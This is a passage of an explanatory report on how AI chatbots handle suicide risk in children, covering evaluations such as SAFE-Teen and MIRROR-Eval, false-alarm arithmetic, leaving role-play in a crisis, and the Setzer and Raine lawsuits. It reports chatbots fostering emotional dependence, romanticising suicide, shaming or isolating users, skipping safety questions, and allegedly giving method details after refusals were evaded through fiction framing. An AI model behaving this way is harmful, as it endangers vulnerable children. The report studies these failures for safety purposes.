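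The researchers scored the clinicians and the models with F1, which combines the share of suicidal statements found with the share of flagged statements that were in fact suicidal. A perfect score is 1. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns. In every family of models, scores fell further into the transcript. Larger and newer models scored higher, but their scores also fell.

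Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. A long conversation therefore makes a strong model less reliable, but not necessarily less reliable than a person. When Kalinich and colleagues extended the test to 1,500 turns for the twelve best models, scores fell most in conversations designed to mislead the model, so content mattered as well as length.

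Part of the problem may be that so much text follows the instructions. Repeating them late in a therapy transcript recovered about 89% of the lost performance, but only 38% in the adversarial condition. A company could easily apply this by reminding the model at intervals to look for signs of suicide risk. But the models in this study only had to label a statement they were given, while a chatbot in a real conversation would first have to pick out the statement that matters.

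#### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognise when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. In the company's tests of long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. The figure is hard to use because OpenAI did not give the starting rate. It could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or one from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most of these conversations without a safe response.

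The makers of Sona, a wellbeing chatbot, report that its instructions list indirect warning signs such as hopelessness, feeling like a burden, giving possessions away and sudden calm after depression (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*). When several occur together, Sona should ask directly about safety. This is a sensible rule for teenagers' hints, because each sign is common on its own but several together are much rarer. After the conversation ends, a separate language model reads the complete transcript and decides whether to alert a clinician. This model has the most context, but it reads the transcript too late to change anything Sona wrote.

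### Memory between conversations

When a child opens a new chat, the chatbot may have no record of the last one. If the boy with the letter to his little brother asks for help with it in a new chat, the request looks like an ordinary writing task.

OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them in rare, high-risk situations, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but has not said how long. In its tests spanning several conversations, responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI again did not give the starting rate.

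An inaccurate summary can cause harm for as long as ChatGPT keeps it. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries scored lower for factual accuracy (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance to safety (4.93). If a summary records the plot of a girl's short story as her own plan, ChatGPT may treat her next question about history as a warning sign. Two siblings sharing a tablet could cause the same confusion.

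Sona's rule limits that damage. Its transcript reader receives up to five summaries of earlier conversations, but Glasner and colleagues explain that these cannot trigger an alert without evidence in the current conversation. The drawback is that a child who disclosed on Monday and mentions nothing worrying on Friday sets off no new alert. In its own reply, a chatbot would only need to mention that the child was having a very hard time earlier in the week and ask how things are now.

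A chatbot also has no record of what a child has told other products. If a teenager confides in a companion app and later asks a general assistant for dangerous information, neither has all the evidence of risk. Some deterioration also barely shows in what the child writes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can develop even when no single reply is unsafe. A service could detect that a 14-year-old has begun chatting until 4 a.m. every night, even if none of the messages mention death.

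### Estimating the user's age

A user's age determines which protections apply, though it does not show whether they are suicidal. Since many children give a false date of birth, some companies estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as signals how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, how use changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. For example, a user who is often active at 4 p.m. on school days and asks many algebra questions is probably a teenager, even if they gave their age as 30.

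Since August 2026, accounts that the system classifies as belonging to under-18s have received a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, this version limits sensitive content and avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

Age prediction can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would go without the protections meant for them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version.

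Mistaking a child for an adult is worse than mistaking an adult for a teenager. An adult who is given the teenage version loses some features but can get them back with a selfie or an identity document, although some resent having to prove their age. A child using the adult version may never find out that the protections are missing. This supports OpenAI's policy of applying the teenage protections when the system is unsure of a user's age.

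A chatbot doesn't need to estimate a user's age when the user states it. Four of the chatbots that Clark tested, the two companion apps and two characters on Character.AI, asked users to confirm that they were 18 or over, but kept talking to a user who gave a much younger age in the conversation. When a child writes "I'm 14", the chatbot should apply the protections for a 14-year-old, whatever the account details say.

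### Does it help to tell the model that the user is a teenager?

The largest test of this question is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and the evaluation company Vals AI. Twelve US clinicians with 2 to 26 years of experience helped design it. They wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering urgent dangers such as suicide and abuse, medical and psychological advice, and attachment to the chatbot. For each scenario, they specified what the teenager would write first, what they might reveal later and what a safe reply should include.

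A language model then played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. When the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for instance, the teenager agreed in one copy and refused in another. When the chatbot asked about something the teenager had held back, she might answer plainly, give part of the answer, hint at it or deny it. This produced 983 versions of the 106 scenarios.

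Mock and colleagues ran the versions with 18 chatbots, both with no extra instructions and with a "teen-aware" prompt, for a total of 32,555 conversations. The prompt stated that the user was aged 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency or crisis support. A second language model, the judge, scored the conversations on 22 safety criteria.

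| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Failing to respond to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

These percentages describe each chatbot's worst performance across several attempts, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it did so in any version. The 43.3% is therefore not the share of conversations in which chatbots failed. The percentages also include only scenarios in which the criterion applied. Indirect suicide risk came up in 435 cases without the prompt, and the chatbots failed in 225 of them.

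The prompt reduced every chatbot's overall failure rate, but the rates still differed widely between models. Without the prompt, they ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 on its highest reasoning setting to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the criteria for urgent danger, which include suicide, the rates with the prompt ranged from 10.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 48.5% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

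The prompt helped a great deal with emotional dependence but not with indirect suicide risk, most likely because its instructions on dependence told the models plainly what to avoid. An instruction not to engage in romantic role-play is easy to follow, because the teenager has usually asked for the role-play. An instruction to help teenagers in immediate danger is useful only once the model has recognised the danger, and the model can't work out what "my family won't have to worry soon" means just from knowing that the user is 15. A prompt that listed indirect signs, as Sona's does, might work better, but SAFE-Teen did not test one.

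The teenager's willingness to cooperate also affected how often chatbots failed. Without the prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and by 1.6 points with it. Disclosing less had a smaller effect than pushing back or declining help on the criteria the researchers compared.

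#### Recognising a risk without acting on it

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and nine of the chatbots saved that text in full. Mock and colleagues used it to distinguish failures to recognise a risk from failures to act on it. Another language model read the reasoning at the point where a criterion first applied, and judged whether it identified the risk and whether it planned the steps the criterion required.

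When the chatbot's reasoning did not identify the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan all the required steps, 58% failed. When it did both, 14% failed. So in these conversations, recognising the risk helped little unless the chatbot also planned steps such as asking about suicidal intent or finding an adult who could help.

In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified the risk in its reasoning but deliberately skipped or postponed a required step, and 68% of those replies failed. It almost always did this because the teenager had refused. In one example, Grok 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm and decided not to ask about it. A clinician who has just heard a child mention self-harm would ask anyway, even though it is often polite to respect a refusal.

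The reasoning also showed that a model can mention a hint without recognising the danger. For the details that clinicians had marked as important in the teenager's first message, the model treated them as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned them without connecting them to any danger 30% of the time, and left them out 1% of the time. The share treated as a concern rose to 79% after a partial disclosure and 89% after a full one.

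These figures cover all the safety criteria, including abuse, medication and eating disorders, so they are not rates for suicide risk alone. The comparison also doesn't prove that better planning would prevent the failures, since the cases in which a model spots a risk and makes a full plan may be easier. And a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what led to its reply.

#### How reliable are the simulated teenagers and the automated judge?

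Four clinicians rated how realistic the simulated teenagers were. Of their 12 ratings for the model the researchers chose, seven were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic". But no teenagers checked the messages, and clinicians mostly hear how young people talk to clinicians, which may differ from how they talk to a chatbot. A simulated user also follows a scenario written in advance, while a real child may contradict herself, or leave partway through and come back joking.

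The judge agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of the ratings that had one, but most of those ratings were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 were about how well the chatbot had handled a situation, and agreement on those was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, partly over when asking about risk protects a teenager and when it introduces a worry that wasn't there.

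The judge could only pass or fail a reply on indirect suicide risk, though it could give partial credit on many other criteria. Some of the 52% may therefore be kind and useful replies that didn't ask the right question. The researchers also tested the models through programming interfaces, which leave out classifiers, banners and alerts that a company may have added to its app, so a teenager using the app might have better protection than the study measured.

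The 52% is still imprecise, but the comparison between the two conditions is more trustworthy than either figure alone because the scenarios, simulated teenager and judge were the same with and without the prompt. The same set-up detected a 39-point fall in failures on emotional dependence, so it could have detected a large improvement on suicide risk if there had been one.

### Why most alarms can be false

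Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Imagine a service with 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. OpenAI estimates that the same proportion of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% would correctly flag 1,425 of the users at risk and wrongly flag 9,985 who are not.

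| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,410 users the detector flags, 1,425 (about one in eight) are at risk. It wrongly flags only 1% of users who are not at risk, but there are 666 of them for every user who is, so most flags are false alarms. Flagging the 75 at-risk users it misses would barely change the share of flags that are correct. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users who are not at risk (a specificity of 99.9%), there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and about three in five flags would be correct.

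Published accuracy figures are rarely precise enough to show which of these situations a company is in. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's transcript reader on conversations that experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 harmless ones, a specificity of 99.4%. At that rate, about one in five flags in the imaginary service would be right. But with only 309 harmless conversations, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 97.7% to 99.8%, which means that the share of correct flags could be anywhere from one in 16 to more than two in five. The test also left out ambiguous conversations, which are the hardest to classify.

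How often a flag is right depends on the proportion of users at risk as well as on the detector. If 1% of the million users were at risk instead of 0.15%, about half of the original detector's flags would be right. In Sona's trial, which recruited adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, about a fifth reported some suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire at the start. Clinicians later completed 71 assessments after alerts from the questionnaire or from conversations, and found no suicide risk in 42% of them. That is far better than seven wrong flags in eight, but risk was much more common in this group. No comparable figure exists for children using a general assistant.

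Whether one right flag in eight is good enough depends on what the chatbot does next. If it only asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", 9,985 people get a question they didn't need, and 1,425 people at risk get a chance to say so. Some of those who didn't need the question will be annoyed or puzzled, but the classroom trial by Gould and colleagues found no sign that being asked does harm. The answers also help separate the right flags from the wrong ones, since the boy with the *Romeo and Juliet* essay can explain that he is writing about the play.

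If every flag alerted a parent or sent police to the child's home, the same detector would cause 9,985 false alarms. These would frighten families and force some children to face a parent they had good reason to avoid, and parents might ignore the next alert. A child who had been joking could decide never to mention suicide to a chatbot again. A chatbot therefore needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm than to ask the child a question. That evidence could be a clear answer from the child or a second check by a trained person.

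Requiring more evidence also means missing more children. A second check that removed nine in ten of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases would leave 1,354 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. It would also drop 71 people at risk, on top of the 75 the detector had already missed. In practice, the two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, since a message that is hard for one to classify is likely to be hard for the other.

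In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts, but no parent received an alert. ChatGPT may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it without reaching the threshold for an alert. Outsiders could tell these cases apart if companies published sensitivity and specificity separately for questions and for alerts.

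## When and how should a chatbot leave a role-play?

Unlike the girl with the biology quiz, many children talk to a chatbot that is playing a character. To respond to a crisis, the chatbot has to interrupt the story.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, aged 14. For months he had been messaging chatbots on Character.AI, where anyone can create a character for others to talk to. His mother, Megan Garcia, says she learned only after his death that he had been in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot named "Dany", according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Dany imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*.

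In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and Google, which had hired its co-founders. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) summarises her central allegation, that Setzer killed himself shortly after the chatbot encouraged him. Movieguide's *Google, Character.AI to Settle Wrongful Death Suit* quotes an exchange in which he asked the character what it would say if he could "come home" right now, and it asked him to. The complaint also alleges that the company did not offer help or tell his parents when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

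No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the federal court in Florida dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms. Fortune (2026) reports that they also agreed in principle to settle other families' lawsuits, and that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

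Around the time of Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI added a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line when they typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. A year later, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025, limit it to two hours a day until then, and introduce a new system for checking ages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the ban took effect on that date. Character.AI gave teenagers "Stories" instead, in which they pick characters, a genre and a premise, then make choices that steer the plot (TechRadar, *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*).

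Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). On 2 December it named a buyer, which plans to keep the platform running for existing users. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the accounts of under-18s will not pass to the buyer. A child's account that gives a false adult age presumably would.

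Even a ban that worked perfectly would cover only one app, and general assistants can play characters too.

### Why a persona gets in the way

A persona usually starts as a written description given to the model before the conversation. For example, it might describe a queen who loves the user and must never leave character. The model then writes what such a queen would plausibly say. That character wouldn't know about the 988 crisis line, and telling the user that she is a computer program would break the instruction to stay in character.

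A story can also make dangerous words seem innocent. A queen who asks an absent lover to come home is asking him to travel, but to a boy who has talked about suicide, the same words can mean that he should die to be with her. The wish to join AI friends "in eternity" in Clark's test was ambiguous in the same way.

A model can slip into this kind of writing even without an assigned persona. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots narrate their users' lives, examines ChatGPT's conversations with Zane Shamblin, a young man who died by suicide. As he sat in his car preparing to die, ChatGPT told him that he had made "a story worth reading". The study notes that this reply suited the tone of the conversation but ignored what was about to happen.

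Companies also have a reason to keep a role-play going on companion apps, because they design the apps for engagement. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine people, two of them with depression, in conversations with Replika in its boyfriend or girlfriend mode. A second model gave each of Replika's 1,674 replies one label. It labeled 90.9% as supporting or echoing the user, 3.3% as steering the conversation elsewhere, and only 1.4% as refusing something, setting a limit, explaining that Replika isn't human or beginning crisis guidance.

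Replika wrote 372 of these replies to the two depressed users, and none fell into that last group, even though the users' scenarios included hopelessness and the belief that other people would be better off without them. The labelling model judged 6.2% of replies harmful in one of those suicidal scenarios and none in the other, but a reply can be harmless by this standard without asking about suicide or mentioning anyone who could help. Replika did far worse when a depressed user wanted to withdraw from other people. The model judged 46.9% of its replies in that scenario harmful, and some told the user that they needed nobody else.

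Supportive replies were most often harmful when the simulated user announced an intention to do something risky (71.8%). Only one of the 79 replies that redirected the conversation or set a limit was harmful. This doesn't prove that setting limits prevents harm, because many of those 79 replies came in easier conversations, such as those with anxious users. But it fits the researchers' advice that a companion chatbot should move from echoing the user to gentle disagreement, limits or redirection when signs of risk appear.

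Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test with two romantic characters on Character.AI, where 35.7% of replies were harmful, compared with 15.2% on Replika. The simulated users appear to be adults, and the labelling model matched human labels for only 84% of the response types checked. The results are therefore better evidence of a general tendency to give harmful replies than of how often a child would receive one.

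### Is a kind character safer than a cruel one?

If a persona causes trouble, a company might allow only kind characters. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Its evaluation, MIRROR-Eval, was developed by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. It compared three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist) that ran on the same model. It also covered Replika and four general assistants without a persona.

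A language model played six people in crisis, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy, each at two stages, suicidal ideation and suicidal planning. The researchers ran ten conversations for every combination of chatbot, person and stage, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5.4 then marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour, or "red flags". These included agreeing with a hopeless belief, making suicide sound peaceful, shaming the user and presenting the chatbot as better than human company.

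| Companion | Red flags per conversation, ideation | Red flags per conversation, planning | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best friend | 10.6 | 21.2 | 85.0% |
| Bully | 14.8 | 19.7 | 86.7% |
| Therapist | 12.2 | 17.9 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 | 76.7% |

The bully character did the most harm at the ideation stage, mainly by shaming users. Once the user was planning suicide, the best friend character produced slightly more red flags than the bully. It almost never shamed anyone, but it agreed with harmful beliefs about twice as often as the bully did. A kind character that stays in the story can make suicide sound like a good ending. In one conversation, an elderly widow described her preparations to die, and the friend retold these as scenes in a story and called them loving and practical.

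The therapist character had the highest share of conversations with five or more red flags. It mocked one suicidal man for his drinking. Liao and colleagues suggest that the word "therapist" may have made the user less guarded and given the insults more authority.

Companion apps rarely referred users to crisis services. At the ideation stage, they did so in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for general assistants. At the planning stage, general assistants gave a referral in 96.7% of conversations and companion apps in only 17.9%, so about four out of five planning conversations with a companion app went 20 turns without one. The Character.AI characters also recognised the danger less often at the planning stage. The judge found that they fully recognised it in 62% to 88% of conversations about ideation, depending on the character, but in only 17% to 28% of those about planning.

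Among general assistants, five or more red flags appeared in 10.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% with GPT-5.5, 35.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% with Grok 4.3. Grok's replies often identified the danger and gave crisis line numbers, but one such reply also told a 13-year-old that she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

MIRROR-Eval can't show whether role-play explains the gap between companion apps and the better assistants, because the two groups also differ in their models, their makers' instructions and their filters. Grok's results show that a chatbot can do badly without playing a character. A fairer test would run the same model with and without a persona.

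The flag counts are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the red flags, but this doesn't show that the judge labeled real transcripts correctly. The judge also comes from OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, and it may flag explicit talk of planning more readily than hints. Liao and colleagues set their scenarios in Singapore, and only two of the six simulated users are children. They tested the apps in mid-2026, after Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s, so a real 13-year-old could have had these conversations there only on an account that passed as an adult's.

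Even so, the main result doesn't depend on small differences in scoring. Brewster and colleagues also found that companion apps handled adolescent health crises worse than general assistants did.

### Breaking character step by step

None of these studies compared ways of leaving a role-play, so the steps below are based on the failures they found and on how clinicians talk to suicidal children.

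The check for suicide risk should run outside the persona, so that it doesn't have to weigh a child's safety against staying in character. After each message, a separate model that isn't playing a character can read the whole conversation and look for signs of risk. It needs to know the story's setting, or it will mistake fictional battles for emergencies.

The check must then determine whether the character or the child is in danger. Role-players often use names, the third person or asterisks around actions to separate themselves from their characters. A child is probably talking about real life if they stop doing this, mention things outside the story, such as school on Monday or a mother downstairs, or give the same reason for wanting to die in two unrelated stories. A child asking whether the character will be waiting after death is a warning sign even when the question fits the plot,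 because the child may believe that dying is the only way to meet the character.

These signs don't help when children play themselves, for instance in a romance with the chatbot's character. The child is then not speaking as someone fictional, so the chatbot should treat any talk of dying as the child's own.

If it is still unclear whether the child or the character is in danger, the chatbot should pause the story and ask one plain question, such as "Are you, yourself, thinking about killing yourself?" The chatbot must not ask this in character, because the child could answer in character too, and nobody would know whether the answer was true. It is also better not to ask "Is this you or your character?", since a frightened child could easily say it was the character. If the child has already plainly disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should break character at once without asking who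 is speaking.

To break character, the chatbot says that it is stepping out of the story and that it is an AI. It stops using the character's name, pet names, accent and stage directions. On a companion app, the character's picture and voice should disappear too. Otherwise the child may see a plain message under the character's portrait and think the character is in a strange mood.

If the character urges the child to get help, the child can treat the plea as a scene to play. Some people might still prefer this approach because the child trusts the character, and a queen who begs her king to wake his mother may well be more persuasive than an unfamiliar voice. But her plea also makes the relationship with her the reason to stay alive. That reason is fragile because she can disappear with an update, and she may also be a reason to die for a child who hopes to join her.

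After breaking character, the chatbot gives the same crisis reply it would give any child. The reply should be at least as warm as the character was. A girl who has been called "my love" for an hour and then gets a paragraph of impersonal policy language will reasonably think she has done something wrong.

The chatbot shouldn't return to the story merely because the child says it was a joke, since teenagers may disclose real suicidal thoughts as jokes. If the only worrying line was about a fictional soldier and the child calmly explains the plot, the story can continue. But if the child has disclosed something about their own life, the chatbot should stay out of character for the rest of the conversation, even if the child insists that they are fine.

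### Why a pop-up is not enough

The app generates the pop-up separately from the model that plays the character, so nothing in the story can stop it from appearing. But once the child closes the pop-up, the role-play can continue, and the character may ask the child to come home even though the child has just seen a message to get help.

In one MIRROR-Eval conversation, a simulated middle-aged man described his suicidal plans for 18 turns to a model playing the best friend before a content filter interrupted. On the next turn, the model resumed the story and narrated his plan in detail. The filter had detected the problem late and had not changed the role the model was playing.

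A chatbot needs to do more than sympathize. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists a reported case of a girl who repeatedly told a Character.AI chatbot called Hero that she had suicidal thoughts. Hero responded with empathy but never directed her to crisis resources.

A better design takes the model out of character when the outside check finds a real danger. The app replaces the persona's instructions with instructions for handling a crisis. This may not be enough, because the conversation still contains hundreds of messages in the character's voice, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. The app could instead have a fresh model take over, starting from a short factual summary of what the child has disclosed. The pop-up can stay on the screen as a backup.

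### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality in their products. But whatever a business instructs, Claude must direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and it must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same in every role.

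OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has included principles for users under 18 since December 2025. These rule out immersive romantic role-play with teenagers and apply the restrictions on self-harm even when the user calls the request fictional.

These rules would have applied to much of what Garcia alleges, but to different parts of it. OpenAI's ban on romance prevents one kind of attachment from forming, but it still allows a fantasy adventure or a friendship, in which a child can also disclose suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's rule on danger to life applies to any story, though a model could technically satisfy it with a single line about emergency services and then return to the character. Neither rule helps if the model fails to detect the danger, as models often did in SAFE-Teen.

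### A worked example

In this fictional example, a 15-year-old boy is writing a story with a chatbot. The chatbot plays Ilse, the commander of a besieged fortress, and the boy plays Tomas, a wounded soldier. The boy writes that Tomas drops his shield and tells Ilse to leave him at the gate because he isn't worth the bandages.

This is dark, but the name, the third-person narration and the wound all belong to the story. The chatbot can continue the role-play and have Ilse refuse to leave him behind.

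Twenty minutes later, the boy writes, "tbh same as tomas. if i wasnt at school monday nobody would notice. would u wait for me on the other side".

A poor reply would have Ilse swear to wait for him at any gate. Her promise would be loyal and well written, but it would tell a lonely boy that she will be there when he dies.

A good reply might begin, "I'm stepping out of the story now. I'm an AI, not Ilse, and I want to talk about you. Feeling like nobody would notice if you weren't there sounds really lonely. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The chatbot would then ask which adult he could tell tonight and give the crisis and emergency numbers, as in the biology example.

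The boy's message contains several of the signs described above. He has stopped writing as Tomas and compares himself with Tomas instead. He also mentions his school, which isn't part of the siege, and asks Ilse to meet him after death. The chatbot therefore doesn't need to ask whether this is part of the plot.

Suppose he answers, "lol no its just for the story, bring ilse back". The chatbot could write, "You're not in trouble, and I'm not going anywhere. But the part about Monday sounded like your own school, so I'd like to talk about that before we write any more. What's been happening there?" This gives him an easier question to answer than the one about suicide, and it doesn't accuse him of lying.

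If the boy then writes that he has eaten lunch alone since September and sometimes wishes he were dead, the chatbot can ask whether he has thought about killing himself and help him write to an adult he chooses. If he asks for Ilse, the chatbot's character, again, it can offer to continue the siege story another day and keep him company as itself for now. When the story resumes, the chatbot shouldn't have Ilse promise to meet anyone after death.

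### Does breaking character feel like abandonment?

Children can become very attached to characters, and losing one hurts. After Character.AI announced its ban, one teenager wrote of crying "for days", and a 13-year-old said she was losing her memories with the chatbots, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends and a therapist weren't available. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the company hadn't addressed the possible psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people who depended on the app.

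If a chatbot is the only confidant of a child in crisis, a sudden change of voice could confirm the child's belief that everyone leaves. Some researchers also doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot helps. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, cites an article by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, *Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky*.

But these teenagers were grieving the permanent loss of a product, often when they were not in crisis. A chatbot that breaks character in a crisis drops the persona but continues the conversation. It can tell the child why it has stopped the role-play, that the story is saved, and that it will keep answering. Ending the chat or locking the account at that moment would take away both the character and the chatbot the child was talking to.

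Reactions to the ban were also mixed. Dataconomy (2025) quotes a self-described teenager on a forum who was angry about it but happy that "my addiction might be over finally". Such comments suggest that a child can resent an interruption and still benefit from it, though they can't show how most teenagers felt.

A chatbot that stays in character leaves the child with a character that can't safely discuss what is happening. It should risk upsetting the child by leaving the role-play rather than risk playing along with a suicidal plan. Companies can reduce the risk of upsetting the child by mentioning at the start of a role-play that the chatbot will step out if the user seems to be at risk. A child who already knows this is less likely to take the interruption as a punishment.

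### Do young writers need dark fiction?

Teenagers write about death for many ordinary reasons, such as enjoying horror, studying a tragedy at school or missing someone who has died. A chatbot that stopped every story at the first death would be of little use to them, and some would move to an app with fewer protections.

A chatbot doesn't need to leave a role-play just because a character is suicidal, since what matters is whether the child writing it is in danger. It can help write the friend who notices or the family that grieves. When a scene is dark but there is no other sign of danger, a gentle question between chapters is enough, such as "Is any of what Tomas feels like what you feel?" The question also gives an opening to a child who has been using the character to find out how someone would respond. If the child says no, the chatbot should not ask again after every sad scene, though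 a new sign of danger is a reason to ask again.

The chatbot should refuse to include workable details of a suicide method, even in a story. A character's death can be believable without details that a reader could copy. Adam Raine's family alleges that he got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying his requests were for fiction. The chatbot can end the scene before the death or begin the next one afterwards, as many novelists do, with very little loss to the young writer's story.

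## Why is repeating a helpline number not enough?

Most large AI companies have their chatbots name a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. A chatbot can easily add a number to a reply, whether the rest of the reply is good or bad. The best-known dispute over how much these referrals help concerns Adam Raine.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his devices. In August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

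According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, Spanish verbs and California's driving laws. By late autumn he was writing that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. In December he wrote that it calmed him to know he could kill himself.

The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI never stopped a conversation. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

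According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes with "perfunctory crisis resources" added, and offered to help him write a farewell letter. His parents also allege that it kept him from his family. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother knew only the side he chose to show. When he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to.

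OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says the chatbot pointed him to help more than 100 times. The company also argues that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT. The complaint itself quotes a message in which Adam says he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

Both sides' counts could be accurate, but neither measures how good ChatGPT's replies were. The 1,275 mentions of suicide may include supportive replies and referrals to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, whose full name contains the word. Some of the 100 referrals may have come in replies that were otherwise poor. To judge the replies, a reader would need to see the rest of each message and what ChatGPT wrote after Adam ignored the advice.

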